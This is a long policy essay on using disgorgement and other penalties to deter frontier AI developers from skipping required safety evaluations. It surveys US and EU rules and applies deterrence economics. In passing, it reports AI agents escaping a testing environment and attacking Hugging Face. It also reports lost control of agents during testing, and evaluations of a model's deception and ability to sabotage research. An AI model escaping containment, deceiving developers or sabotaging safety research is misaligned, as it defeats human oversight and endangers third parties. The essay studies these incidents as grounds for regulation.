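# Taking away capability gained by breaking AI safety rules: can disgorgement deter frontier developers?

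## Safety rules for frontier developers and the penalties for breaking them

Disgorgement is a court order that makes a wrongdoer give up the gain from a wrong. The amount depends on that gain rather than on the victim's loss. Courts use it, for example, against a trustee who profits from trust money or a trader who profits from inside information. Whether it could also work against a company that breaks a safety rule while building advanced AI is a newer question, and a harder one because money may be the smaller part of what the company gains. The company may also get a more capable model, or the same model some weeks sooner. A capability gain is whatever a developer can do, or can do sooner, because it broke a safety rule. The candidate remedies would destroy the model, keep it off the market, or make the company give up computing power or pay its cost. The need for these remedies depends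 on what the existing rules require and on the penalties for breaking them.

### From training to release

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. It trains a model by running vast amounts of text and other data through a neural network and repeatedly adjusting the numbers inside it until the output improves. Those numbers are the model's weights, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill for federal oversight of these companies, similarly defines a weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how the model turns an input into an output.

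Training takes compute, the chips and processing time that a developer uses to train, study and run models. In its *Section-by-Section Summary* of the bill, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan puts the threshold for a frontier model at more than 10²⁶ operations (a hundred trillion trillion), counting both the original training run and later substantial modifications.

As the model nears completion, the developer tests it for dangerous abilities and behaviour. A test that a rule demands before use or release is a required evaluation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety document for a coding model, illustrates the work involved. To judge how well the model could hack, OpenAI tested it on professional-level security puzzles, real flaws in web applications, and 15 simulated networks that it had to break into from start to finish, with 16 attempts at each network. The model broke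 into 80 percent of the networks, compared with 53 percent for its predecessor. Two outside firms, Irregular and Apollo Research, ran further tests on a "near-final" version. Testers who need a near-final model cannot start until training is almost over, so their weeks of testing can delay the release.

If the tests reveal a danger, the developer needs safeguards, which are the measures a rule requires to keep a model from causing harm. For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful hacking requests, monitored conversations for misuse, asked frequent users of the riskier functions to verify their identity and sent some high-risk traffic to a weaker model. OpenAI called this a "months-long" effort. Some of the burden continues after release, because the developer has to keep monitoring and some customers get a worse product than they wanted.

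A developer can benefit from a model before releasing it by using it internally, including for research. The FRONTIER Act counts a model as deployed only when the developer makes it available to a third party, so internal use does not count as deployment. The bill would still require large developers to explain how they decide on internal use.

A developer can save time or money at nearly every one of these steps. It can drop or shorten an evaluation, release a model before the safeguards are ready, use a model for internal research before anyone has assessed it, or spend less on the testing environment. The last of these is the central allegation in a lawsuit that California brought against OpenAI in November 2026. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models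 in a "flawed and exploitable testing environment". In July 2026 hundreds of AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of that environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI, for about two and a half days. OpenAI disclosed the attack, but the state's account of why it happened remains an allegation.

### What the rules demand and what a breach costs

No American state requires a frontier developer to pass a fixed list of government tests. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that would have required safety testing of some models before release. OpenAI and other large companies opposed the bill and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, as The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026) recounts. In September 2025, Newsom signed SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish their own safety frameworks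 and report critical safety incidents to the state.

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets penalties for missing documents, forbidden statements, unreported incidents and failure to comply with the developer's own framework. A court can impose up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the Attorney General can sue. A "required evaluation" under SB 53 is therefore one that the developer has promised in its framework, so a developer that promises fewer evaluations can be penalized for skipping fewer.

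New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow the same pattern. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists all three state laws as enacted by October 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's June comparison, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, puts the top penalty in New York and Illinois at $3 million, for repeat violations. Both states also require incident reports within 72 hours, while California generally allows 15 days. Illinois also requires independent audits.

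The European Union's AI Act goes further. It requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce the serious risks they find. Article 101 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, lets the European Commission fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. That power took effect in August 2026, a year after the duties did.

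Two bills in the U.S. Congress would impose daily penalties. One of them, the FRONTIER Act, would still let developers write their own safety frameworks, but these would have to meet federal minimum requirements, and an outside auditor would check compliance every year. The largest developers would also have to retain a licensed verification organisation to judge whether their precautions are adequate. The penalty for breaching these duties would be up to $1 million per violation per day, and Trahan's office says that defying an emergency order to suspend a model would carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day. The bill would also bar states from imposing new obligations of this kind, a provision aimed at the California, New York and Illinois laws. LegiScan's tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), listed the bill as introduced and referred to two House committees on 23 July 2026, with no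 later action.

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), which Senator Josh Hawley introduced, would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data or weights on request, and no one could deploy an advanced system without doing so. Violators would be fined at least $1 million per day, with no stated maximum. But the bill sets no pass mark, so a developer that cooperated fully and got alarming results could still release its system. The ban would also not stop internal use, because the bill counts only access outside the developer's custody as deployment.

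| Rule | Status in late 2026 | Main demands | Most money a breach can cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | In force since January 2026 | Publish and follow own safety framework; report serious incidents | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (New York), as amended | Enacted | Much the same, with incident reports in 72 hours | $3 million for a repeat violation |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Enacted | Much the same, plus independent audits | $3 million for a repeat violation |
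| AI Act (European Union) | Fining power since August 2026 | Evaluate the most capable models; reduce serious risks | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| FRONTIER Act (U.S.) | Bill, introduced July 2026 | Framework that meets federal minimums; yearly audit; outside verification for the largest developers | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for defying an emergency order |
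| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (U.S.) | Bill, introduced September 2025 | Take part in federal testing before deployment | No maximum; at least $1 million per day |

The state figures are uncertain because they depend on how a court counts violations. California's penalty clause does not specify whether a six-week breach is one violation or 42, one for each day. The Future of Privacy Forum said that the $1 million daily limit in an earlier draft of the federal proposal might be more lenient than the state laws, under which an attorney general could perhaps charge several violations on the same day. No court has yet had to decide how to count them. Of the laws already enacted, only the European one ties its maximum penalty to the size of the company.

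The White House has instead used a one-page pact, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump called "morally binding". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that it sets out four layers of checks on the companies, among them evaluations by outsiders and independent oversight at board level, and refers vaguely to future laws or regulations. Basu mentions no penalty for a company that ignores it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but called it only "a start".

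### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

An early public allegation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. At the start of February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its published safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. The system card described safeguards meant to stop hackers from misusing the model. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported a complaint from the Midas Project, a watchdog group. According to the group, the framework also required safeguards against the model itself deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do, and OpenAI did not appear to have put those in place.

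OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous", but said it had meant the extra safeguards to apply only when high cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that ability, based on indirect tests and the judgement of internal experts. It also said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

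Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, answered that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not rule out the autonomy in question because an earlier, weaker model already led public rankings for completing tasks alone. Midas also argued that the company should have fixed any unclear wording before the release.

OpenAI's system card contains evidence for both sides. Its section on simulated networks says the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". That is in tension with OpenAI's reply, although the improvement may not have reached the level the framework referred to. Apollo Research found low rates of covert deception but a stronger ability to sabotage AI research when told to, with a score of 0.88 out of 1 compared with 0.75 for GPT-5.2. This evidence doesn't settle what the framework required, but the dispute exposes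 a weakness in a law that enforces self-written rules, because the company that drafted the unclear sentence is also the first to interpret it. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little.

Attorney General Rob Bonta's office told Nolan in February that it was committed to enforcing California's AI laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The July attack then revived the accusation. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026), Johnston pointed out that the models behind the attack had reportedly worked alone for days, which would seem to meet OpenAI's own condition for requiring the missing safeguards. California's penalty clause makes failure to comply with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework punishable. The article calls the framework a voluntary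 commitment, which is accurate only for what OpenAI chose to write into it.

Even so, the state said the attack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. In August OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation.

Bonta opened a formal investigation into the attack and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued on 16 November. The complaint's front page cites California's unfair competition law and its public nuisance law, but not SB 53. The complaint opens with the Hugging Face attack, not with GPT-5.3-Codex. Still, some of the conduct it describes is of the kind that SB 53 penalises. Bonta alleges that OpenAI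 failed to comply with its own internal policies and put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. He also says that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it answered his subpoenas with little beyond public material and redacted messages. Johnson (2026) asked OpenAI for comment but printed no reply in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*.

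The February allegation has therefore not led to a public ruling on what SB 53 requires, or to a fine that would show how a court counts violations.

### Six weeks early: an invented example

Suppose a frontier developer skips a required evaluation and releases its model six weeks early. If each week of this head start is worth $100 million, the developer gains $600 million. Suppose also that the detection probability, the chance that a regulator finds and punishes the breach, is 25 percent. These figures are all hypothetical.

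Under SB 53, the breach would cost at most $1 million if a court treated it as a single violation, and $42 million if each day counted separately. A repeat offender in New York or Illinois would face $3 million per violation. The FRONTIER Act's ordinary penalty would also be $42 million for one violation lasting the full six weeks, or 7 percent of the $600 million gain. A prosecutor would have to prove 15 separate violations, each lasting all 42 days, to raise that maximum above $600 million. The Risk Evaluation Act's penalty starts at the same $42 million and could go higher, but the Act doesn't tie it to the gain. The European maximum reaches $600 million for a developer with worldwide turnover of $20 billion a year. The developer pays any of these penalties only if caught, which in this example happens one time in four.

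The assumed value of $100 million a week, or $5.2 billion a year, is roughly three times the average weekly revenue of the smallest company in the FRONTIER Act's top tier. That tier begins at gross revenues of $5 billion over three years, or about $32 million a week. For the leading developers, the assumed value looks modest. Basu reported in September 2026 that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion in new funding at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion, and the whole $600 million is 2 percent of that $30 billion.

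Revenue and valuation are only rough guides, because a week's lead is not worth the same as a week's sales. Many customers would have bought the model six weeks later anyway, which lowers the figure. But others would have signed with a rival in the meantime, and a developer that uses the new model in its own research may reach the next one sooner. These effects could raise the figure well above $100 million. The 25 percent is even less certain, because regulators have hardly begun to enforce these laws and there is no record from which to estimate it.

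## What disgorgement is and how it differs from fines and damages

Most of the American penalties described above start from a dollar figure that lawmakers set in advance, whereas disgorgement starts from the violator's gain. It covers only gains from interfering with someone else's legal rights, according to the Supreme Court's decision in *Kokesh v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2017), a case that the US financial-markets regulator (the SEC) brought.

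*Brief of Remedies and Restitution Scholars* (Laycock, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) describes a 1936 Kentucky case about a man who ran a cave as a tourist attraction. About a third of the cave lay under his neighbour's land. The neighbour had lost nothing, since the only entrance was on the operator's property, but the court still ordered the operator to hand over a third of his net profits.

Suppose the operator sold $150,000 in tickets and spent $60,000 on guides, lighting and advertising. His net profit is $90,000, so he owes his neighbour a third of that, $30,000. Other remedies would give quite different results.

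| Remedy | What sets the amount | Result in the cave case |
|---|---|---|
| Compensatory damages | The victim's loss | Nothing, or a token sum |
| Disgorgement | The wrongdoer's net gain from the wrong | $30,000 to the neighbour |
| Fine | A statute, or a judge's view of how serious the wrong was | Perhaps $5,000 to the state, whatever the cave earned |
| Return of a specific thing | The thing itself | The neighbour regains control of his part of the cave |
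| Forfeiture | Property connected with an offence | The state takes the ticket money, or the lamps used on the tours |

Lawyers use "restitution" both for giving back a specific thing and for giving up a profit. Someone who wants a specific thing back has to trace it to particular property in the defendant's hands, while a claim for profits needs only a sum of money. Forfeiture is closer to disgorgement. Fletcher, Mintz and Hornak write in *How 9th Circ. Ruling Deepens SEC Disgorgement Circuit Split* that the SEC and the courts long treated disgorgement as the agency's counterpart to criminal forfeiture. But forfeiture can also reach property that made no profit, such as a car used in a crime.

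### How courts measure the gain

The leading opinion on measuring disgorgement is *Liu v. SEC*, reproduced in Dieken (2020), *Liu v SEC (Disgorgement in SEC Equity)*. Charles Liu and his wife raised nearly $27 million from foreign investors for a cancer-treatment centre, and Liu spent nearly $20 million of it on supposed marketing and salaries. The trial court ordered the couple to pay the full amount they had raised, less $234,899 still in the project's accounts. The Supreme Court sent the case back because a disgorgement order cannot exceed net profit, and the trial court had not worked out which expenses were legitimate. An inflated salary may just be profit "under another name", but rent and treatment equipment arguably had some value apart from the fraud.

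A defendant can usually deduct marginal costs, meaning the extra costs of producing the disputed revenue. Whether it can also deduct overhead is more contentious, and *Counting the Beans* (Roach, 2008) is about that question. The answer would matter a great deal to a frontier developer, which spends heavily on a model before the first customer pays. If a court let the developer deduct a share of its training costs from six weeks of revenue, the developer might have no profit to give up, even if the head start was worth $600 million. Deducting only marginal costs avoids that result, because the developer would have paid for the training run with or without the breach.

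The gain must also come from the wrong. In a 1940 case that Laycock and colleagues discuss, the film studio MGM copied a play for one of its scripts. The playwrights received 20 percent of the film's profits, the lower court's most generous estimate of what the copied material had contributed.

Dividing profits by contribution can give a very different result from comparing them with what the defendant would have earned by obeying the law. The Kentucky court divided by contribution and took a third of the cave operator's profits. Under the comparison, he would have owed nothing if tourists would have paid just as much for a tour that stopped at the property line.

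*Snepp v. United States* (1980) is probably the closest case to a skipped safety evaluation. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the agency without submitting it for the review his employment agreement required. The government conceded that the book contained no classified information. As Laycock and colleagues recount, the Supreme Court still took all the profits. Justice John Paul Stevens objected in dissent that the CIA would have had to clear the same book, so Snepp had earned nothing by skipping the review.

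A developer that skipped an evaluation its model would have passed could use Stevens's argument to claim that it gained only six weeks, not all of the model's earnings. Under the majority's approach, it might owe all of those earnings. However, Snepp had a duty of loyalty to the CIA, much like a trustee's duty to a beneficiary, and a developer has no such duty to its regulator.

The amount a defendant owes also depends on their state of mind. The main American reference on the subject is the *Restatement (Third) of Restitution and Unjust Enrichment* (2011), a summary of the case law from the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Courts often follow it, though it doesn't bind them. Under the *Restatement*'s rule, which the federal appeals court for the western states quotes in *United States Securities and Exchange Commission v. Sripetch* (2025), a "conscious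 wrongdoer" owes "the net profit attributable to the underlying wrong". Someone who uses another person's property by honest mistake generally owes only the value of the use. An old timber case cited in *Liu* makes a similar distinction, allowing an innocent trespasser to deduct the labour cost of cutting the trees.

The Restatement counts a person as a conscious wrongdoer if he knows of the wrong or goes ahead despite a known risk of committing one. A developer that knowingly skipped an evaluation would face the harsher rule. One that relied on its own reading of an unclear safety framework, as OpenAI did over GPT-5.3-Codex, could argue for the milder rule, but it would have to explain why it hadn't seen the risk that its reading was wrong. The Restatement also requires the claimant to produce only a reasonable approximation of the gain, and any remaining uncertainty counts against the defendant.

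### Kokesh, Liu and Sripetch

The SEC began asking courts for disgorgement in the 1970s, when no statute expressly gave it that power. Over time it obtained orders for much more than the defendant's own profits, and it often sent the money to the Treasury. The Supreme Court has since reviewed the practice three times.

In *Kokesh*, the Supreme Court unanimously held that disgorgement, as the SEC used it, was a penalty and therefore subject to the five-year federal time limit on government suits for penalties. Charles Kokesh, who owned two investment-advice firms, had misappropriated $34.9 million from four companies, $29.9 million of it outside that period. The Court reasoned that the SEC was enforcing a public law, that it wanted to deter others, and that victims often received nothing. Disgorgement could also exceed the wrongdoer's own gain, since some courts had made people who passed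 on inside information pay over profits that only their contacts had made.

*Kokesh* put the remedy in doubt. The SEC's authority rested on a statute that allowed "equitable relief", and equitable remedies, which judges developed for cases where ordinary damages were inadequate, do not include penalties. In *Liu*, the Court kept disgorgement but limited it to awards that do not exceed net profits and that go to victims. Within months, Congress added "disgorgement" to the SEC's list of powers and set a deadline of five or ten years for seeking it, depending on the violation.

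On 4 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled unanimously in *Sripetch v. Securities and Exchange Commission* that the SEC can obtain disgorgement without showing that victims lost money. Ongkaruck Sripetch had run fraudulent schemes involving at least 20 penny-stock companies, in some cases talking up shares and then selling them. The SEC sought more than $4.1 million. Sripetch argued that the SEC had no evidence that investors had lost money, so there were no victims to pay. Justice Neil Gorsuch's opinion rejected that argument, relying on cases like the Kentucky cave case, in which courts had taken profits from people whose victims had lost nothing.

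This helps the case for using disgorgement against AI developers, since a skipped evaluation may cause no measurable loss. But under *Sripetch*, the defendant must still have violated a victim's legally protected interest. The US Chamber of Commerce worried that the SEC would seek disgorgement for breaches that violate no investor's rights, and the Court did not address the point because Sripetch had not disputed it. A skipped evaluation that leads to no accident is very likely a breach of this kind, because the developer has broken a duty to the public and no particular person has a claim to its profits.

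The Court also left open where the money goes. The SEC argued that the new statute lets it keep disgorged profits without linking them to specific victims, and the justices assumed the opposite for the sake of argument. They also haven't decided what happens when it isn't feasible to find and pay the victims. In a separate opinion, Justice Clarence Thomas pointed out that the SEC obtained orders for $6.1 billion in disgorgement in 2024 and returned only $345 million to victims. That comparison overstates the gap, because the SEC collected less than $6.1 billion. The agency told the Court that 88 percent of the money it collects is earmarked for distribution, though it conceded that some of that may never reach anyone.

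Where the money goes affects who decides the case. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Seventh Amendment gives a defendant the right to a jury when the SEC seeks civil penalties for fraud, so the agency cannot impose them through its in-house judges. The amendment covers traditional legal claims but not equitable ones, and an order that only returns unjust gains can count as equitable. The more disgorgement resembles a fine paid to the government, the stronger the argument for a jury.

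Thomas would go further and require a jury whenever the SEC uses its new disgorgement power. Appeals courts already disagree on whether that power is equitable. Patterson Belknap's *Supreme Court Reaffirms Disgorgement in Sripetch, But Jury Question Looms* suggests Thomas may find allies, noting that Gorsuch co-wrote a 2016 memorandum in favour of making juries the default in civil cases.

Under these rulings, if Congress authorised only "equitable relief" in a federal AI law, a regulator might be denied disgorgement for lack of a victim. Congress could instead direct that the gain go to the Treasury whether or not anyone has a claim to it, but a court would then probably treat the order as a penalty and give the developer a jury trial. This would slow enforcement but not prevent it. The Seventh Amendment doesn't bind state courts, so California could face different limits if it added disgorgement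 to SB 53.

### How the EPA prices late compliance

Under its 1984 civil penalty policy, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tries to set a penalty that recovers at least the economic benefit a company gained by breaking a rule or obeying it late, plus an amount for the seriousness of the breach. Legally this is a fine, and the EPA doesn't need to identify a victim to compensate. In *Tull v. United States* (1987), the Supreme Court held that defendants facing such fines in federal court can have a jury decide whether they broke the law, although the judge may set the amount.

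The agency calculates the benefit with a computer model called BEN, which compares the cost of complying on time with what the company spent. Suppose a factory puts off buying a $10 million filter for two years, and money in its business earns 8 percent a year. It still has to buy the filter, so its gain from the delay is the return on $10 million over two years, or about $1.66 million. It also avoids running costs of $500,000 at the end of each year, which come to $1.04 million with a year's return on the first $500,000. The total benefit is about $2.7 million, before BEN adjusts for tax and inflation.

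In its 1984 policy, the EPA also recognised that a company could gain a competitive advantage, for example by winning customers from rivals who had paid for their filters. This gain proved much harder to estimate than the cost of a filter, because there is no record of the sales a company would have made if it had complied. The agency has to estimate how customers and rivals would have behaved, and avoid counting the same money twice if the company used its savings to cut prices. In the early 2000s the EPA studied gains of this sort, including those of a company that starts operating before it has approval, and asked its outside science advisers to review the work. BEN still covers only delayed and avoided costs, so any other gain needs a separate analysis in each case.

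In the invented AI example, the EPA's standard method could estimate how much the developer saved on staff time and testing by skipping the evaluation. It would leave out the $600 million, because that comes from reaching the market six weeks early.

### Four conditions for taking a gain away

For ordinary disgorgement, a court must be able to identify the gain, measure it, separate it from honest gains and make the wrongdoer hand it over. The cave case meets all four conditions. The gain was ticket income, the operator's accounts showed the amount, a survey of the cave showed the neighbour's share, and the operator could pay in cash.

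A capability gain is hard to identify, measure and separate from the results of lawful work. A court can identify sales from an early release fairly easily, but internal use of an untested model may improve a developer's research without producing any sales. To measure the gain, the court has to estimate what the developer and its rivals would have done if the developer had obeyed the rule. The Restatement's lenient standard of proof accepts a reasonable approximation, but the court still needs some evidence to base it on. Separating the gain is difficult because a model released six weeks early is mostly the product of lawful work.

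Handing over the gain may be the hardest part of disgorgement. A developer can pay $600 million, but it cannot give back the six weeks it gained or make its researchers forget what they learned. It could give the model's weights to a victim or a rival, but then more people would have access to a possibly dangerous model. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, has instead ordered some companies to delete models built with wrongly obtained data, which takes the gain from the wrongdoer without giving it to anyone else.

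## When taking away the gain deters

Even if a court could take all $600 million from the developer in the invented example, breaking the rule might still have been worth the risk, because the developer pays only if a regulator catches it. The economist Gary Becker gave this problem its modern form in *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), first published in 1968.

### The multiplier

Becker assumes that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from spending the same time and money on something else. In his account, offenders have the same motives as other people and differ only in their costs and benefits. Applying this to a frontier developer also requires assuming that it knows roughly how likely a regulator is to catch it and can pay whatever a court orders. It must also be risk-neutral, meaning that it minds a one-in-four chance of losing $400 million as much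 as a certain loss of $100 million.

Call the gain from the breach G, the detection probability p and the sanction S, where S is everything the developer must pay after a regulator catches it, including any gain it hands back. With probability 1 − p, the developer gets away with the breach and keeps G. With probability p, it ends up with G − S. On average the breach is worth

(1 − p)G + p(G − S) = G − pS

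so the developer breaks the rule whenever G is greater than pS.

Disgorgement sets the sanction S equal to the gain G. This leaves an expected gain of (1 − p)G, which is above zero unless regulators catch every breach. To reduce it to zero, S must equal G/p, where 1/p is the multiplier. At a detection probability of 25 percent, the multiplier is 4, so full deterrence in the six-week example takes a sanction of $2.4 billion.

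| Sanction | Amount | Expected cost at 25 percent | Expected gain left |
|---|---|---|---|
| One $1 million penalty | $1 million | $250,000 | $599.75 million |
| $1 million a day for 42 days | $42 million | $10.5 million | $589.5 million |
| Disgorgement | $600 million | $150 million | $450 million |
| Gain times the multiplier | $2.4 billion | $600 million | Nothing |

Disgorgement does far better than the two fixed penalties but still leaves the developer with three-quarters of its gain. A court couldn't make up the difference by ordering more disgorgement, because *Liu* limits the remedy to net profit. The other $1.8 billion would have to come from a penalty authorised by a legislature. RICO, the American federal statute against organised crime, already allows a fine of up to twice the gross profits, as Polinsky and Shavell (1993) note in *Should Liability Be Based on the Harm to the Victim*.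 But doubling is enough only if regulators catch at least half of all breaches.

Income tax in the United States shows that taking back the gain plus a bit more can do little to deter. In 1995 the government audited 1.7 percent of individual returns, and the usual penalty was 20 percent of the unpaid tax. In *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, a survey of the field, Polinsky and Shavell (2005) calculate that someone who underpaid by a dollar could expect to pay about two cents for it.

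The required sanction is very sensitive to p, the probability of detection. The developer in the example would have to face a sanction of $6 billion if p were 10 percent, but only $1.2 billion if it were 50 percent. A regulator that thought it caught 30 percent of breaches when it really caught 25 percent would set the sanction at $2 billion and leave the developer an expected gain of $100 million. The developer, however, decides based on its own estimate of p, which may differ from both the regulator's estimate and the true rate.

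Doubling the probability of detection deters a risk-neutral company exactly as much as doubling the sanction. Becker pointed out that people with experience of the courts tend to think certainty matters more than severity, and that in his model this is true only for offenders who like risk. Companies that spend billions on training runs with uncertain results may well like risk. If so, raising the probability of detection through better inspections would deter them more than raising the sanction by the same percentage. A bigger sanction would also give them an extra reason to hide a breach, unlike better inspections.

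Mistakenly penalizing developers that comply also weakens deterrence, because it reduces the benefit of obeying. If a developer that ran every evaluation still had a 5 percent chance of being penalized, breaking the rule would raise that chance by only 20 percentage points, and the sanction would have to rise to $3 billion to deter it. Such mistakes could occur under laws like SB 53, because a company and a regulator can read the same safety framework differently.

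Repeat breaches might make the multiplier smaller. *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (Stigler, 1974; first published in 1970) gives the chance of at least one conviction in n offences as 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the chance of conviction for each offence. A developer that skipped evaluations for four models, with an independent 25 percent chance of detection each time, would have a 68 percent chance of being detected at least once. If a regulator that found one breach could then prove and punish all four, a penalty of about $880 million for each would be enough, instead of $2.4 billion. The regulator would need old test records and a time limit long enough to cover the earlier releases.

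### Pricing a breach or stopping every one

A sanction of G/p should stop every breach. Economists usually recommend a sanction equal to the harm divided by the detection probability, which stops only the breaches that do more harm than good. Polinsky and Shavell's survey gives the example of a firm that can either discharge a pollutant or pay to haul it to a waste site. An expected fine equal to the harm works like a price, so the firm pollutes only when hauling would cost more than the damage.

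The two approaches can give very different results for a skipped evaluation. Suppose skipping it creates a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion. The expected harm is $1 billion and the harm-based sanction is $4 billion, so the developer obeys. If the chance is one in 100,000, the expected harm is only $10 million and the sanction is $40 million, so the developer releases early and risks paying. Under the harm-based approach that is the right outcome, because the six weeks are worth $600 million to the developer and cost everyone else an expected $10 million.

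In his 1984 article *Prices and Sanctions*, Berkeley law professor Robert Cooter proposed a way to choose between the two. He defines a price as money charged for doing what is permitted and a sanction as a penalty for doing what is forbidden, according to *The Carrot and the Stick* (American Enterprise Institute, 1985), a summary in the institute's journal *Regulation*. He recommends prices when officials can measure the harm in each case but don't know how much of the activity is best, and sanctions when they know how people ought to behave but can't measure the harm.

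A skipped evaluation for catastrophic risk fits Cooter's description of a sanction much better. It is easy to say that the developer should have run the evaluation. But nobody can say with any confidence whether the chance of disaster was one in a thousand or one in 100,000, and the difference between those odds moves the price from $4 billion to $40 million. The developer doesn't know either, because it needed the evaluation to find out.

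A reasonable objection is that many models released without a required evaluation would have passed it. In those cases the breach gives customers a useful product six weeks sooner and leaves nobody worse off, so stopping all such breaches has a real downside. However, a regulator can drop a useless test or grant a waiver in advance, and then the decision rests with someone who doesn't stand to make $600 million from it. Pricing makes more sense for a minor breach, such as publishing a routine document two days late, where the harm is small and officials can roughly estimate it. Heavy penalties for unclear duties can also backfire, since people who can't tell exactly what is required may take wasteful precautions.

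Becker accepts that if every offence did more harm than good, and enforcement cost nothing, penalties should be high enough to eliminate the offence. Stigler objected to counting offenders' gains as a benefit to society, and asked what evidence there was that society valued the utility someone got from murder or arson. His objection is fair for arson but weaker for an AI developer, because users benefit from earlier access to a good model. The case for stopping every skipped evaluation therefore has to rest on how large the danger is and how poorly anyone can estimate it beforehand.

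### Errors in measuring the gain

Polinsky and Shavell argue in their 1993 paper that gain-based liability is a poor way to deter even acts that society wants to stop. Suppose someone gains $1,000 from a harmful act and the court will estimate the gain at $950. The act still earns $50, so the person goes ahead, whether the harm is $2,000 or $200,000. A sanction based on harm leaves much more room for error. If the harm is $10,000 and the court estimates it at $7,000, the person still loses by going ahead.

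They illustrate the difference with a calculation for a million people whose gains and harms each range from $1 to $100. If the court can misjudge both gain and harm by up to $1, social welfare (total gains minus total harms) falls 32 percent below its best level under gain-based liability and less than 1 percent under harm-based liability. If the court can misjudge harm by up to $25, the declines are 35 percent and 4 percent.

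These figures depend on people knowing in advance which way the court will err. A developer usually wouldn't know, and a risk-neutral one that expected the errors to cancel out would have no reason to count on a low estimate. Polinsky and Shavell still find gain-based liability inferior when people can't foresee the errors, but partly because wrongdoers in their analysis can also avoid being found at fault. The multiplier is meant to correct for that.

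A developer might, however, have good reason to expect a low estimate. Its staff know much more than a court about what six weeks were worth, and some of the benefit to its research may never appear in any accounts. If the court put the gain at $570 million, 5 percent too low, and multiplied it by four, the developer would still profit by $30 million on average. A court would be unlikely to get within 5 percent when estimating a gain of this sort.

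Harm-based liability is also hard to apply here, because it requires at least a rough estimate of the harm, and estimates of a catastrophic risk can differ by a factor of a hundred. Polinsky and Shavell also suggest a compromise of charging the gain plus an extra amount to cover underestimates. This looks like the better choice for skipped evaluations. With a 50 percent margin on top of the multiplier, a correct estimate would produce a sanction of $3.6 billion, and the court could underestimate the gain by up to a third without making the breach profitable.

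The sanction would also have to apply whether or not the breach caused an accident. The same paper gives the example of an act that earns $100 and has a 50 percent chance of causing $500 of harm. If the wrongdoer gives up the gain only when harm occurs, the expected cost is $50 and the act still pays. A skipped evaluation is likely to have a much lower chance of causing harm. If that chance were 1 percent, and disgorgement applied only after an accident, the developer's expected cost would be at most $6 million.

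### Companies that can't pay and managers who don't

A sanction of $2.4 billion has its full effect only on a developer that can pay it. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) covers this limit, which economists call the judgment-proof problem. A start-up with $500 million in assets that makes the assumed $600 million by releasing early can lose at most $1.1 billion. With a one-in-four chance of being sanctioned, its expected cost is $275 million, so it still expects to gain $325 million from the breach, however large the sanction.

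The largest developers could pay the full $2.4 billion, which is 8 percent of the new funding OpenAI was seeking in September 2026. It is about 75 weeks of revenue for the smallest company in the FRONTIER Act's top tier. But if the detection probability were 1 percent, the sanction would have to be $60 billion, which even some of the leading developers would struggle to pay.

Charging for the harm only after a disaster makes the problem much worse. Polinsky and Shavell's survey compares two penalties for using a substandard chemical tank that has a 10 percent chance of rupturing and doing $10 million of damage. The state can charge the owner $10 million after a spill or $1 million for using the tank. Both deter equally well if the owner has the money, but many more owners have $1 million. Similarly, a developer that could never pay for a trillion-dollar disaster may be able to pay a penalty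 for skipping the test. If even that penalty is more than the offender can pay, Becker accepts that other punishments, such as prison, have to partly replace fines. For a company, an order to delete or withdraw a model might serve some of the same purpose, since it doesn't depend on the company having cash.

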